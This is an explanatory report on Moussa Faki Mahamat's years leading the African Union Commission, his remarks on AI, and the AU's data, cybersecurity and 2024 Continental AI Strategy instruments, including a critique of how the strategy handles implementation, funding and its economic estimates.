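# Moussa Faki Mahamat and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

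## Moussa Faki Mahamat, his office and his statements on technology

Moussa Faki Mahamat (born 21 June 1960) is a Chadian politician and diplomat who chaired the African Union Commission from March 2017 to March 2025. The Commission is the secretariat of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa. During Faki's eight years as chair, the AU adopted a digital strategy, a data policy framework and, in July 2024, a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AI Strategy). The Commission's departments prepared these documents and member states approved them. Faki's recorded remarks on AI are few and short. He spoke far more often about the AU's dependence on outside funding and about governments that ignore what they have agreed to. Both problems affect whether an African AI policy can have any effect.

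### Career

Faki comes from Biltine, a town in eastern Chad. He studied law in Brazzaville, in the Republic of the Congo, and went into exile when Hissène Habré took power in Chad in June 1982. He returned in June 1991, after Idriss Déby had replaced Habré, and made his career under Déby. He managed the national sugar company in the late 1990s, ran the president's office from 1999 to 2002 and directed Déby's 2001 election campaign. After a year as minister of public works and transport, he became prime minister in June 2003 and resigned in February 2005 during a civil service strike. He was foreign minister from April 2008 to January 2017.

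In his farewell address of February 2025, which the AU published in English as *Statement by HE Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2025), Faki said that Déby had also initiated his candidature for the AU post. Africa's heads of state elected him in January 2017 and re-elected him in February 2021 for a second four-year term, the last the rules allowed. He came to digital policy as a lawyer and former foreign minister, and he usually mentioned technology in connection with diplomacy, money or education.

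### How the African Union decides

Heads of state and government form the Assembly, the AU's highest decision-making body. Their foreign ministers form the Executive Council. Ambassadors in Addis Ababa sit on the Permanent Representatives Committee, which prepares the Council's work, and ministers for particular fields, such as communications, meet in Specialised Technical Committees. The AU lists several other organs, including the Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflict and threats to security, and a Pan-African Parliament.

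A policy usually starts as a draft from a department of the Commission. The relevant ministers review it, the Executive Council or the Assembly adopts it, and each government is then responsible for carrying it out. Adoption does not necessarily bring money. In its *Décision sur les rapports des Comités techniques spécialisés* (February 2024), the Executive Council took note of the ministerial committees' reports and stressed that the resulting decisions should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the African Union. Under such a condition, ministers can approve a policy without giving the Commission any new staff or budget for it.

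The AU no longer holds a full mid-year summit. Capital Ethiopia's *Ministers of Foreign Affairs meeting seeks to advance Africa’s political and socioeconomic* (2024), which reproduces an AU press release, describes the smaller meeting that replaced it. The Assembly's bureau meets there with the regional economic communities, the blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa that carry out much of African integration. The foreign ministers meet just before. The Executive Council approved the AI Strategy at one of these sessions, in Accra in July 2024.

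An AU treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and only once enough of them have done so, which can take years. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014, and it came into force in June 2023. A policy document such as the AI Strategy needs no ratification and creates no legal duty. It takes effect in a country when its government turns it into national law, policy and spending, a step AU officials call domestication.

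Press reports sometimes confuse the chairperson of the Commission with the chair of the Union. The chair of the Union is a serving head of state who presides over the Assembly, normally for a year. Faki worked with eight of them: Alpha Condé of Guinea, Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Félix Tshisekedi of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Macky Sall of Senegal, Azali Assoumani of the Comoros and Mohamed Ould Ghazouani of Mauritania. Both chairs often attend the same event. Faki greeted Kagame as the Union's chair in the opening lines of his speech at the China–Africa summit in Beijing on 3 September 2018 (*Allocution du Président de la Commission de l'Union africaine*, 2018).

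The chairperson of the Commission is the AU's chief executive and legal representative, but he cannot compel member states to act. Faki complained about this towards the end of his tenure, in a February 2024 speech to the Assembly that Financial Afrik (2024) published in full. He told the heads of state that the holder of his office lacked the room to act quickly on strategic questions, and that he felt free to raise the matter because any solution would come too late to concern him. He said that 93% of the decisions taken from 2021 to 2023 had not been carried out, and blamed a habit of deciding things without the political will to apply them. He did not explain how the figure was calculated, so the exact number should be treated with some caution. He also criticised regional blocs for overriding continental decisions. In his view, subsidiarity, the principle that leaves a matter to the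 regional level where that level can handle it, had turned into substitution.

### Agenda 2063

Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan, has seven aspirations: prosperity through inclusive growth and sustainable development; an integrated and politically united continent; good governance, democracy and human rights; peace and security; a strong cultural identity; development driven by Africa's people, especially women and the young; and an Africa with influence in the world. The AU works towards them through ten-year plans, the first of which ran from 2014 to 2023.

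AU officials regularly cite the plan to justify new policies, including those on technology. Its aspirations are so broad that almost any digital policy fits under one of them, so funding is a better guide to the AU's priorities. At the launch of the plan's second decade, the Executive Council decided to set up a fund to support it. In July 2024 Faki reminded the ministers of that decision and asked for concrete measures, complaining of a "terrible paradox" in which the AU kept creating new entities and then did little to make them work.

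### Remarks on digital technology and AI

Faki's fullest known remark on AI comes from that July 2024 speech to the Executive Council in Accra, *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2024). The AU's website dates the speech to 18 July, the opening day of the session that approved the AI Strategy. Most of the speech concerns the budget, the G20, reparations for slavery and colonialism, and various AU agencies. Near the end, he discussed the UN Summit of the Future, which was due to be held in New York that September.

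He gave the summit's major theme as "Governing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity", though the meeting also dealt with peace, development and the reform of international institutions. He took the theme to imply that AI is ambivalent, since people can use it in ways that contradict accepted ethical principles. He told the ministers that they knew as well as he did how sensitive this was for African cultures, beliefs and values. He said the AU had prepared two documents, an African Digital Compact and the AI Strategy, in "a spirit of critical vigilance". Once the Council had adopted them, they would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the common African position in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted this UN agreement on digital cooperation, including AI, at the September summit.

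In the passage, Faki introduced AI as an ethical and cultural risk and did not mention economic growth. He presented the AI Strategy mainly as a means of bargaining abroad. A document can serve that purpose as soon as ministers adopt it, even if no government acts on it at home. Given the organisation's record, which he had described in February, this was perhaps a realistic use for a policy. However, the summit was only nine weeks away, which left little time.

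Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, rather than Faki, announced the Strategy's approval at a press briefing on 19 July, as Arthur-Mensah reported for the Ghana News Agency in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*. Two days later, Faki addressed the coordination summit in the same city and did not mention AI, in another *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2024). He urged African states to speak with one voice at the G20, and named the reform of international financial institutions, climate change, debt and the energy transition as the strategic issues there.

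At the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, he spoke about digital technology in general. In his *Intervention de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2024), he said that the five objectives of the Global Digital Compact and the actions in the wider Pact for the Future overlapped with the seven aspirations of Agenda 2063. He said the AU already had strategies and action plans in each of these fields, but that scarce funding and failings of governance, which there was no point in hiding, severely hampered them. He asked the rich countries to keep their promises this time, and asked Africa to draw on its own intelligence, will and solidarity. In his strongest statement on technology in these speeches, he counted the conditions for a successful digital revolution among the best keys to the future, but he did not suggest that technology would deliver development unaided.

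Faki mentioned AI once in his farewell address to the Assembly on 15 February 2025. Reviewing the AU's work on education, he spoke of the wish to design a new system for a world where the main challenge had become competition in scientific and technological innovation "and now Artificial Intelligence". The French text, *Allocution du Président de la Commission de l'Union africaine* (2025), contains the same single mention. He credited new forms of communication with amplifying the voices of young Africans, but his account of the AU's achievements omitted the AI Strategy, then seven months old. The Ethiopian broadcaster Fana covered the address at some length in *Outgoing AUC Commissioner stressed the need to renew sense of Pan-Africanism* (2025) without mentioning AI.

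Two of the five speeches include a remark on AI. The five are his speeches at the Assembly in February 2024, the two Accra meetings and the Summit of the Future, and his farewell speech. All date from his last thirteen months in office. He gave many others in his eight years, so the count does not cover his whole tenure, but the African Union adopted the AI Strategy during those months, when he had the most occasion to discuss the subject.

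Part of the explanation is that technology belonged to Abou-Zeid's portfolio. She presented the Commission's work on a digital strategy at the 2019 Transform Africa Summit, according to the African Union's account of the event. An AU commissioner spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris four days before Faki's farewell, according to the African Union press release *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025). Still, the holder of Faki's office was free to take up the subject. One week after taking office, his successor, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti, gave the Peace and Security Council a statement devoted to AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa* (2025).

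### Money, sovereignty and Africa's voice

Faki said much more about funding. The draft budget he presented in July 2024 capped member states' contributions for 2025 at $200 million, down from the $250 million the Executive Council had set in 2023. Faki accepted that many governments were short of cash, but saw two structural problems with the cut. It would make the AU more dependent on its foreign partners, a dependence the ministers themselves regularly criticised. It would also widen the gap between very ambitious policies and the means to pay for them, because partners' funding is volatile and they disburse less than they commit.

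He returned to the funding shortfall in his last week of summit meetings. SenePlus' *Moussa Faki Mahamat alerte sur l'impact du déficit de financement* quotes him as saying that it weighed on the AU's effectiveness and its independence in making decisions. In the farewell address he told the heads of state that nobody could build an independent organisation, a guardian of African freedom and sovereignty, with other people's money. The Peace Fund, which pays for AU work on conflict, was a counterexample. In the French text of his speech to the coordination summit, *Discours de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2024), he reported that the fund had reached its $400 million target and that African companies and banks had promised substantial sums the evening before.

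At the coordination summit, Faki also used "sovereignty" to mean supranationality, the powers that states would hand to common African institutions, rather than an attribute of the state. He wanted the AU to define the fields in which these powers would apply. The two meanings can conflict. Digital sovereignty is control over the data, infrastructure and rules on which digital life depends. A small state may have little chance of securing that control alone against a large foreign company, but a common African rule requires it to give up some control to its neighbours. Faki raised the question of shared powers with the heads of state without proposing an answer, and did not apply it to technology.

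The main gain abroad during Faki's tenure was a permanent AU seat in the G20, the forum of the largest economies, which the G20 granted in September 2023. Faki told the Assembly in February 2024 that the AU now had to make a success of it. By July the Commission had a draft policy on the AU's priorities, and the AU had appointed a sherpa, the official who negotiates for a leader between summits. The African Development Bank and Afreximbank, a trade finance bank, had offered to help pay for the AU's representatives. Faki welcomed the offer but warned that the AU still had to find its own resources. In his farewell address, he said that Africa could not stay silent and inactive while others debated a new system of world economic and political governance, and would have to fight for its place. He was speaking of the international order in general, but rules for AI are among the things governments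 are now negotiating.

### The 2018 reports on the AU headquarters

An episode early in his tenure tested these ideas about independence. China built and paid for the $200 million complex in Addis Ababa where the AU works, which opened in 2012. On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending data to servers in Shanghai. The China Project's *China denies report of bugging African Union building* (2018) summarised the claims that a backdoor in the computer system had let sensitive data out between midnight and 2 a.m. every night from January 2012 to January 2017, and that there had been microphones in desks and walls. Le Monde relied on several unnamed sources inside the AU, who said that technicians had discovered the transfers in 2017 and that the AU had then replaced its servers.

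China denied spying on the AU headquarters. Its envoy to the AU, Kuang Weilin, called the report sensationalist, "preposterous and absurd" on 29 January, according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018). He spoke on the sidelines of an AU summit in the same building, where Faki also played the story down, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018).

Faki gave a fuller answer in Beijing on 8 February, alongside the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018), a Reuters report, quotes him as calling the allegations totally false. He said the AU was an administration and did not handle secret defence files, so he could not see why China would offer it a building and then spy on it. Wang thanked him and suggested that those behind the story felt "sour grapes" over China's success in Africa. In a report in The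 Citizen, a South African newspaper, Faki also used the words "all lies". He was in Beijing to discuss closer cooperation and the opening of an AU office there.

The exchange does not settle what happened. Le Monde's account depends on anonymous witnesses, and both denials came from parties with a strong interest in good relations. As the agencies reported it, Faki's argument was about motive, and he offered no findings from an examination of the servers. That argument is not very strong, because the AU mediates in wars and authorises peace missions, and a foreign government could find its internal papers useful even if they contained no military secrets. The alleged copying had stopped two months before Faki took office, so he was not defending his own record.

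In this episode, Faki did not publicly apply his concern for African sovereignty to the question of who could read the AU's own data. An open accusation would have been damaging for an organisation that could not fill its budget from its members' contributions, and he may have handled the matter differently in private. Relations with Beijing did not suffer. He spoke at the China–Africa summit in Beijing that September and again at the one in September 2024. Xinhua (2024), the Chinese state news agency, reported that at the 2024 summit he praised Xi Jinping's partnership plans as a sign of China's willingness to support modernisation in Africa.

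## The digital strategy, the data framework and the Malabo Convention

The AI Strategy builds on older AU rules about data and digital services. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads it as part of a wider framework that includes the Malabo Convention of 2014 and the Data Policy Framework of 2022. The Digital Transformation Strategy of 2020 set the AU's general targets for the decade. Only the convention is legally binding.

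### The Malabo Convention

Work on the treaty began with a declaration by Africa's communications ministers in Johannesburg in November 2009. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) dates the first draft to 2011. The ministers endorsed a draft in 2012, opponents launched an online petition against it in 2013, and the AU's justice ministers cleared the legal text in 2014. Civil society groups had complained that the draft did too little to protect privacy, and a commentary in The Zimbabwean judged the final version an improvement. The Assembly adopted it in Malabo, the capital of Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014, nearly three years before Faki took office.

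The text, published by the African Union (2014), has three main parts. The first covers electronic transactions. Online sellers must identify themselves and show their prices, marketers need a person's consent before sending most advertising, and a secure electronic signature has the same standing as a handwritten one.

The second part concerns personal data. Each state must set up an independent data protection authority with the staff and money it needs. Organisations must normally declare to this authority that they are processing personal data, and they need its permission for health research and for work with genetic data, biometric data or national identity numbers.

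The third part, on cybersecurity, requires states to adopt a national policy, protect critical infrastructure and criminalise hacking and the interception of data. They must also punish some kinds of online content, including racist material and the denial of genocide.

Article 14(5), the provision closest to AI, bars decisions that have legal effects on a person, or affect them substantially, when those decisions are "based solely on automated processing of data" meant to evaluate that person. A bank would probably break this rule if it let a credit-scoring program refuse a loan with no employee involved. The applicant could also ask what data the bank held and where it came from, have errors corrected and complain to the national authority, which can issue warnings and fines.

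However, this protection is narrow. A bank could get round the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the program recommended. Applicants have a right to enough information to evaluate the processing and object to it, but no explicit right to learn how the program reached its result or to have a person reconsider the case. The convention also works through national law, so it may give applicants little protection in countries that have not passed such a law.

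### Nine years to fifteen ratifications

The convention was to take effect thirty days after the chairperson of the Commission received the fifteenth ratification. Mauritania's arrived on 9 May 2023, and the convention came into force on 8 June. Ratification had been very slow at first. Commission slides from 2018, hosted by the Council of Europe, list only four.

The African Union's (2024) official status list, dated 8 July 2024, shows sixteen parties to the Malabo Convention: Angola, Cape Verde, the Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation*, Digital Watch's summary of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, gives a later count of 17. More states may have joined by late 2026.

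Several of Africa's largest economies were missing from the 2024 list. Nigeria and South Africa had signed without ratifying, while Egypt, Kenya and Ethiopia, which hosts the AU, had not signed. Chad signed in June 2015, when Faki was its foreign minister, and had still not ratified nine years later.

Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024) offer some reasons for the delay in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, a study based on more than 60 interviews. The treaty combines human rights, criminal law and commercial law, so a government that objects to any one part has a reason to put off the whole treaty. States that ignore continental commitments also face no serious consequences.

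Ratification of the Malabo Convention is a poor measure of how well a country protects its citizens' data. Governments can also pass a data law without joining the convention. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?*, two-thirds of African countries now have a data law. Musoni and colleagues cite the view that recent laws in East Africa owe more to pressure from Europe than to the convention. Mozambique ratified the convention in 2019, but in October 2024 Musoni and colleagues found that it still had no data protection law, which the convention requires.

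### The Digital Transformation Strategy

The Commission wrote *The Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)* with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the World Bank, the African Development Bank and several other bodies. Member states amended and validated the draft, and the Executive Council adopted it in February 2020. The strategy has no legal force. It recommends that governments align their digital laws and build a single African digital market by 2030.

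The digital strategy's targets include a connection of at least 6 megabits per second for everyone in Africa by 2030, at no more than one US cent per megabyte, on a device made in Africa that costs no more than $100. At least 30% of the basic online services and content people use should be developed and hosted on the continent, and 99.9% of people should have a digital legal identity. An online training programme was to reach 100 million people a year by 2021 and 300 million a year by 2025. The Malabo Convention was to be in force by 2020.

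The price target of one cent per megabyte is about $10 per gigabyte, which is a lot of money for a poor household.

AI is a small part of the digital strategy. The strategy groups it with the internet of things and other emerging technologies that regulators should prepare for, and lists it among the skills that Africans should learn. The AU did not adopt a strategy devoted to AI until 2024.

The convention missed its 2020 deadline by about two and a half years. Connectivity is also far behind. In a session summarised by Digital Watch, an official of the UN Economic Commission for Africa said that only 38% of Africa was connected and that the figure had risen by just 1% in 2024, which he called unacceptable. At that rate, more than half the continent would still be offline in 2030. CIO Africa's *Africa’s Digital Transformation Strategy At Midpoint* is more positive, describing progress as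 measurable but uneven.

It is difficult to tell how many people the training programme has reached. The plan listed weak monitoring among its weaknesses. It also stated that unless someone fixed the poor coordination between the continental bodies at once, the project was "already destined to fail even before being implemented".

### The Data Policy Framework

The Commission also produced the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), under the guidance of Commissioner Abou-Zeid. GIZ, the German government's development agency, and the think tank Research ICT Africa provided money and technical help. The framework, which the Executive Council endorsed in February 2022, is non-binding guidance for governments.

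The convention covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The framework also covers non-personal data, such as weather records or crop prices, and encourages governments to publish and share more of it. The framework leaves national authorities to define the boundary between the two, but cautions that the boundary can move, because better computing may make it possible to identify people in data that once seemed anonymous.

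The framework compares three approaches to transferring data between countries. Under open transfer, the American model, companies move data freely and largely follow voluntary standards. Under conditional transfer, the European model, data can leave the country once the destination meets set safeguards. Under limited transfer, which the framework associates with China and Russia, the government must approve transfers and may require companies to store data in the country.

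The framework recommends common minimum standards and reciprocity between African states, which is closest to the conditional approach. It also calls for a continental mechanism to manage data flows.

The data framework supports data sovereignty but discourages broad data localisation, or rules that data be kept in the country, as King’ori, Quee and Dorwart point out in *The African Union’s Data Policy Framework*. A state can regulate data without requiring that it be stored within its borders. Under the framework, governments that want localisation should limit it to specific kinds of data and weigh the costs and the possible harm to human rights.

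### National control and a continental market

The case for keeping data at home is partly economic. Musoni and colleagues write that African leaders fear foreign companies will use African data to make products and profits elsewhere, leaving local firms unable to compete. Another grievance is that, according to the framework, current international rules mostly prevent African governments from taxing the profits large platforms earn from African users. Governments also want to keep sensitive records out of reach of foreign states. Demand for local storage may also help pay for local data centres.

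One argument for a continental market is that most African countries are too small to produce the large datasets an AI developer needs to model, say, a regional crop disease, but several together might manage it. The African Continental Free Trade Area also depends on moving orders, payments and customer records across borders. Musoni and colleagues cite an estimate that sharing data can bring benefits worth 1 to 2.5% of GDP, while restrictions can cut trade output by up to 7%. These are general estimates, and the gains for trade within Africa are uncertain because most of the continent's digital trade is with partners elsewhere.

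Security is the weakest argument for data localisation. The AU Data Policy Framework notes that data security depends more on encryption, access controls and law than on a server's location, and that storing all data in one country can make it easier to attack. If Le Monde's 2018 report about the AU headquarters was right, data was sent abroad from servers in Addis Ababa.

The economic argument is harder to dismiss, but it supports African storage better than national storage. The Digital Transformation Strategy already calls for data for public online services to be hosted in Africa, without specifying a country, and for non-personal data to move freely. A small state would still have to trust its neighbours' courts and regulators, which many governments are not ready to do.

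Musoni and colleagues analysed a leaked draft of the free trade area's 2024 digital trade protocol, in which states agree to remove requirements to store data locally but may make exceptions for "legitimate public policy objectives" or essential security interests. A government could probably justify most localisation laws on one of these grounds.

### An example: patient records from two countries

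Suppose a health start-up in Rwanda wants to use patient records from Rwanda and Kenya to train a program to detect tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Rwanda ratified the Malabo Convention in 2019. In autumn 2025, Kenya was still consulting on whether to join, so this example assumes it has not joined.

The convention covers any processing of personal data on Rwandan territory, including the start-up's collection of records. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as written consent or a scientific purpose in the public interest, and health research needs permission from the national authority. These rules would apply to the start-up through Rwandan law. The convention does not apply in Kenya, so the start-up would only have to follow Kenyan law there. The Data Policy Framework encourages both governments to write specific rules for health data, but it places no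 duty on companies.

If the start-up brings the Kenyan records to Rwanda, Kenyan law governs their departure and the convention covers them once they arrive. The convention leaves a gap if the start-up sends the Rwandan records to Nairobi, because it restricts transfers to countries with inadequate protection only when the destination is outside the African Union. Kenya is an AU member, so the restriction does not apply, even though Kenya has accepted none of the treaty's obligations.

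Rwanda's authority has a general power to authorise transfers abroad, and national law may be stricter. Musoni and colleagues found no explicit rules on data flows in the 2008 legal framework of the East African Community, to which both countries belong. A Ghanaian start-up, however, would be subject to a binding West African act of 2010 that requires adequate protection in any country outside that region to which it sends data.

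If the start-up rents computers in Europe, as many would, the convention's test does apply to the Rwandan records. The start-up must either check that the destination protects privacy adequately or ask the authority for permission.

None of the three AU instruments settles the legal status of the trained program. If the start-up has truly removed the patients' identities, the records are no longer personal data, so the convention no longer applies and only the voluntary framework remains. If it has not, a patient may have a right to have an unlawfully held record erased. The 2014 convention does not address whether the start-up must then retrain a program already trained on that record.

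If a hospital turned away a Rwandan patient solely because of the program's output, the patient could rely on Article 14(5) of the Malabo Convention, while a Kenyan patient would have to rely on Kenyan law.

### Criticism and revision

Critics of the convention disagree about its flaws. Akamo (2022) finds it too narrow on security and wants it revised to cover cyberterrorism, hacktivism, espionage and cyberwarfare as well as crime. Musoni and colleagues consider its breadth a shortcoming. Adding Akamo's subjects to the same treaty could make ratification even slower. Diallo, in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, argues for continually updating the text to keep up with technology.

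The framework recommends ratifying the convention first and then exploring additional protocols, which are separate agreements that states can attach to the treaty. This is probably more practical than amending the convention. Any party can propose an amendment, but once the Assembly has adopted it, it needs fifteen ratifications to take effect, as the original convention did. Vellum's *What will cross border transfers on the African continent look like* suggests that Kenya sign reciprocal data agreements with its main trading partners as a stopgap.

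In 2025 the visible effort went into ratifying the Malabo Convention rather than revising it. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2025) reports that, after Cabinet approval, Kenya's data protection office consulted ministries, counties and companies from 18 September to 6 October on joining. In October Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged the remaining states to ratify, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*. The AU Commission was working on a continental cybersecurity strategy, which could cover some of the newer threats without changing the treaty. It is unclear whether any state has formally proposed an amendment.

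Faki's part in these instruments is difficult to trace. As chairperson he was the convention's depositary, the official with whom governments lodge their ratifications. Of the sixteen ratifications on the 2024 list, all but Senegal's, which came earlier, arrived during his tenure. The treaty also required him to report to the Assembly on how the AU would monitor it. These were duties of his office, and they do not show how hard he pressed heads of state to join. Abou-Zeid was the public face of the policies. She signed the foreword to the Data Policy Framework, and her *Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa 2020* (Abou-Zeid, 2023) reported on the strategy's progress to an international audience in September 2023.

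## The Continental AI Strategy of 2024

### Drafting

Africa's communications ministers first asked for joint work on AI in 2019, the year before the AU adopted its digital strategy. Meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, they asked member states to set up a working group. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the group was to study a common African position, a training framework for the whole continent and a think tank to recommend joint projects. In November 2023, the ministers approved a conceptual framework outlining the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up the work.

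The remaining work took five months. The Commission held online consultations from 19 to 24 April on AI's benefits and risks, the skills and infrastructure Africa would need, and cooperation. Anyone could take part, and written comments were due by 25 April, according to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is dated 9 May, so the drafters had two weeks to consider the comments.

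More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June and unanimously endorsed the AI Strategy. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) records an unusual request by Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for communications and science, who chaired the committee's bureau. She said the world should consider "the unique needs and contexts of Africa" when addressing the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

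The ministers also endorsed the African Digital Compact, a statement of common aims for digital technology. The Executive Council had requested it in February, ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future. Abou-Zeid said the compact would help Africa become an innovator and producer in the digital economy as well as a consumer. The Executive Council endorsed the AI Strategy in Accra on 18–19 July.

Abou-Zeid led the work and signed the foreword, in which she urged governments to speed up the strategy's adoption at the national level. Officials from her infrastructure and energy department coordinated the drafting, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support. The AI Strategy recommends several UNESCO products, including its Ethical Impact Assessment, a method for judging how an AI system may affect people. The foreword and acknowledgements do not mention Faki.

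Some civil society groups objected to the pace. On 22 July, Kristophina Shilongo and two organisations, Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, sent Faki and Abou-Zeid an open letter with close to 45 signatories. They asked for full participation in an Assembly meeting at which they expected heads of state to adopt the AI Strategy. The foreign ministers had endorsed it three days earlier. In a later essay, the letter's writers said they had received no reply and that several signatories had asked them for a copy of the adopted text. The African Union posted the text on its website on 9 August.

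The Commission's best excuse for the short consultation was the UN summit in September, for which the Executive Council wanted both documents. Still, six days of online meetings favoured people who already followed AU policy and had a good internet connection. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, acknowledges that the Commission consulted experts from across the continent but finds that it did not adequately consider the most vulnerable users.

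### Aims and main proposals

The AI Strategy has five focus areas: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and abroad. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth.

The strategy has fifteen action areas under these headings. The first is a system of rules and institutions for AI. Four concern the use of AI in government, in priority sectors such as farming and health, in private companies, and in start-ups. Another four cover data and computing power, media literacy, skills, and research. The remaining six are ethical principles, technical safety standards, investment, cooperation between African states, a larger African role in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the world.

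The AI Strategy describes its approach to governance as "multi-tiered". Governments should begin with their existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition, and amend them where AI creates new harms. They should then look for gaps, such as protection for gig workers or the approval of AI as a medical device. National AI strategies, independent oversight bodies and continuing research would complete the system. At the continental level, the AU would write model laws for governments to adapt.

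Three proposals are more specific than the rest. An independent regional ethics board would review applications from research groups to develop new, large AI systems with significant effects on African societies. An advisory board would do research and give technical help to the AU and its members. Governments would keep public registers of the AI systems in use in their countries.

In February 2026 Ghana's revenue authority began using a program called Publican AI at the port of Tema to compare the values importers declare with trade databases and flag anomalies. Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng, in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026), reports that customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks. An importer whose goods the program had wrongly flagged could use a register to learn that the program existed, whether it had caused earlier incidents and how to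 complain, but the register alone would not oblige the authority to correct the mistake.

The ethics board would be harder to make work. The AI Strategy does not define what counts as a large system or give the board power to stop a project. Foreign companies build most of the largest models and would have little reason to apply for approval unless African governments required it for doing business there.

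### What "safety" covers

The chapter on safety is mostly about security and misuse. It defines safe and secure systems as ones that keep intruders out, do not leak data, and have operators who quickly find and contain any breach. The misuse it describes includes disinformation, hate speech, fraud, illegal surveillance and images of child sexual abuse. The chapter cites a British government paper for its list of threats from generative AI.

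The chapter also covers military risks. An AI system might wrongly predict a conflict, leading one state to increase its military readiness and its neighbours to do the same. The proposed remedies are an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and an annual conference.

The AI Strategy says very little about loss of human control. Its survey of earlier initiatives mentions a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI. The AI Strategy also recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but it does not explain what these risks are. It does not discuss the alignment problem that Moorosi had raised in June, or how a government might discover that a system was pursuing the wrong goals.

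### Timetable, money and monitoring

The final chapter divides the work into two phases. In 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to create institutions, write national strategies, train staff and raise money. A review is due in 2027, and the main projects are to start in 2028 and run to 2030.

The chapter does not estimate the cost of any of this. It commits the AU and member states to investing and to seeking money from partners, but gives no amounts. Elsewhere, the AI Strategy proposes a regional fund for responsible AI, a financing strategy and two forums on funding by 2030. The Executive Council's condition that ministers' decisions should cost the AU nothing may help explain the lack of a budget.

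The AU plans to monitor the strategy with an index of each country's readiness for AI and a website showing progress. Member states are to report on their own budgets and targets. The AI Strategy itself has almost no numerical targets, unlike the 2020 digital strategy, which set targets for connection speeds and prices. The 2027 reviewers will be able to check whether the AU held its annual safety conference, but they will have no agreed measure of whether AI has helped farmers or patients.

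### The economic estimates

The AI Strategy supports its case with an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If Africa captured 5% of this, it would gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year.

The multiplication is correct, but the Continental AI Strategy does not justify the 5%. It quotes a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion, or 14% of global GDP, which implies a world economy of about $112 trillion. It also puts the GDP of the African free trade area at about $3.4 trillion, which is roughly 3% of that total. A 5% share of the benefits would therefore be optimistic for a continent short of computers, data and electricity.

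The AI Strategy also estimates that Africa could gain up to $1.5 trillion from AI, which it equates with 6% of the continent's GDP. These figures cannot both be right, because 6% of Africa's $3.4 trillion GDP is about $0.2 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is about 44%. They would match only for an economy of around $25 trillion. The footnote cites *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting firm PwC. The figures may be for a larger region that includes Africa.

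None of the recommendations depends on these numbers, but a finance minister deciding whether to fund them might well rely on the $1.5 trillion figure. The AI Strategy also acknowledges a lack of evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa, which is a better starting point for a budget than that figure.

### Criticism

Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad* reports considerable praise for the AI Strategy, particularly for its timing. Critics have mostly accepted its aims and questioned whether anyone will carry them out.

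The strategy does not bind governments. CIPIT expects fragmented implementation because each country will focus on the parts that suit its own needs. The AU has added to the confusion by producing several overlapping documents. CIPIT lists an earlier white paper and a roadmap from the AU's development agency. *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, by the AU's expert panel on emerging technologies (APET), also describes itself as a "Continental Strategy".

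The best argument for a non-binding document is that it can be adopted quickly. The Malabo Convention took almost nine years to come into force, and an AI treaty could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. A voluntary text also suits a continent where Mauritius has had an AI strategy since 2018 and other states lack reliable electricity.

AI policies across Africa commonly lack cost estimates. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, complains that most have no credible estimates or plans for overcoming poor infrastructure. The AU also has hopes for young Africans, though by its own account three quarters of them lack digital skills. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, warns that they may never bring Africa digital leadership without sustained investment in education and connectivity.

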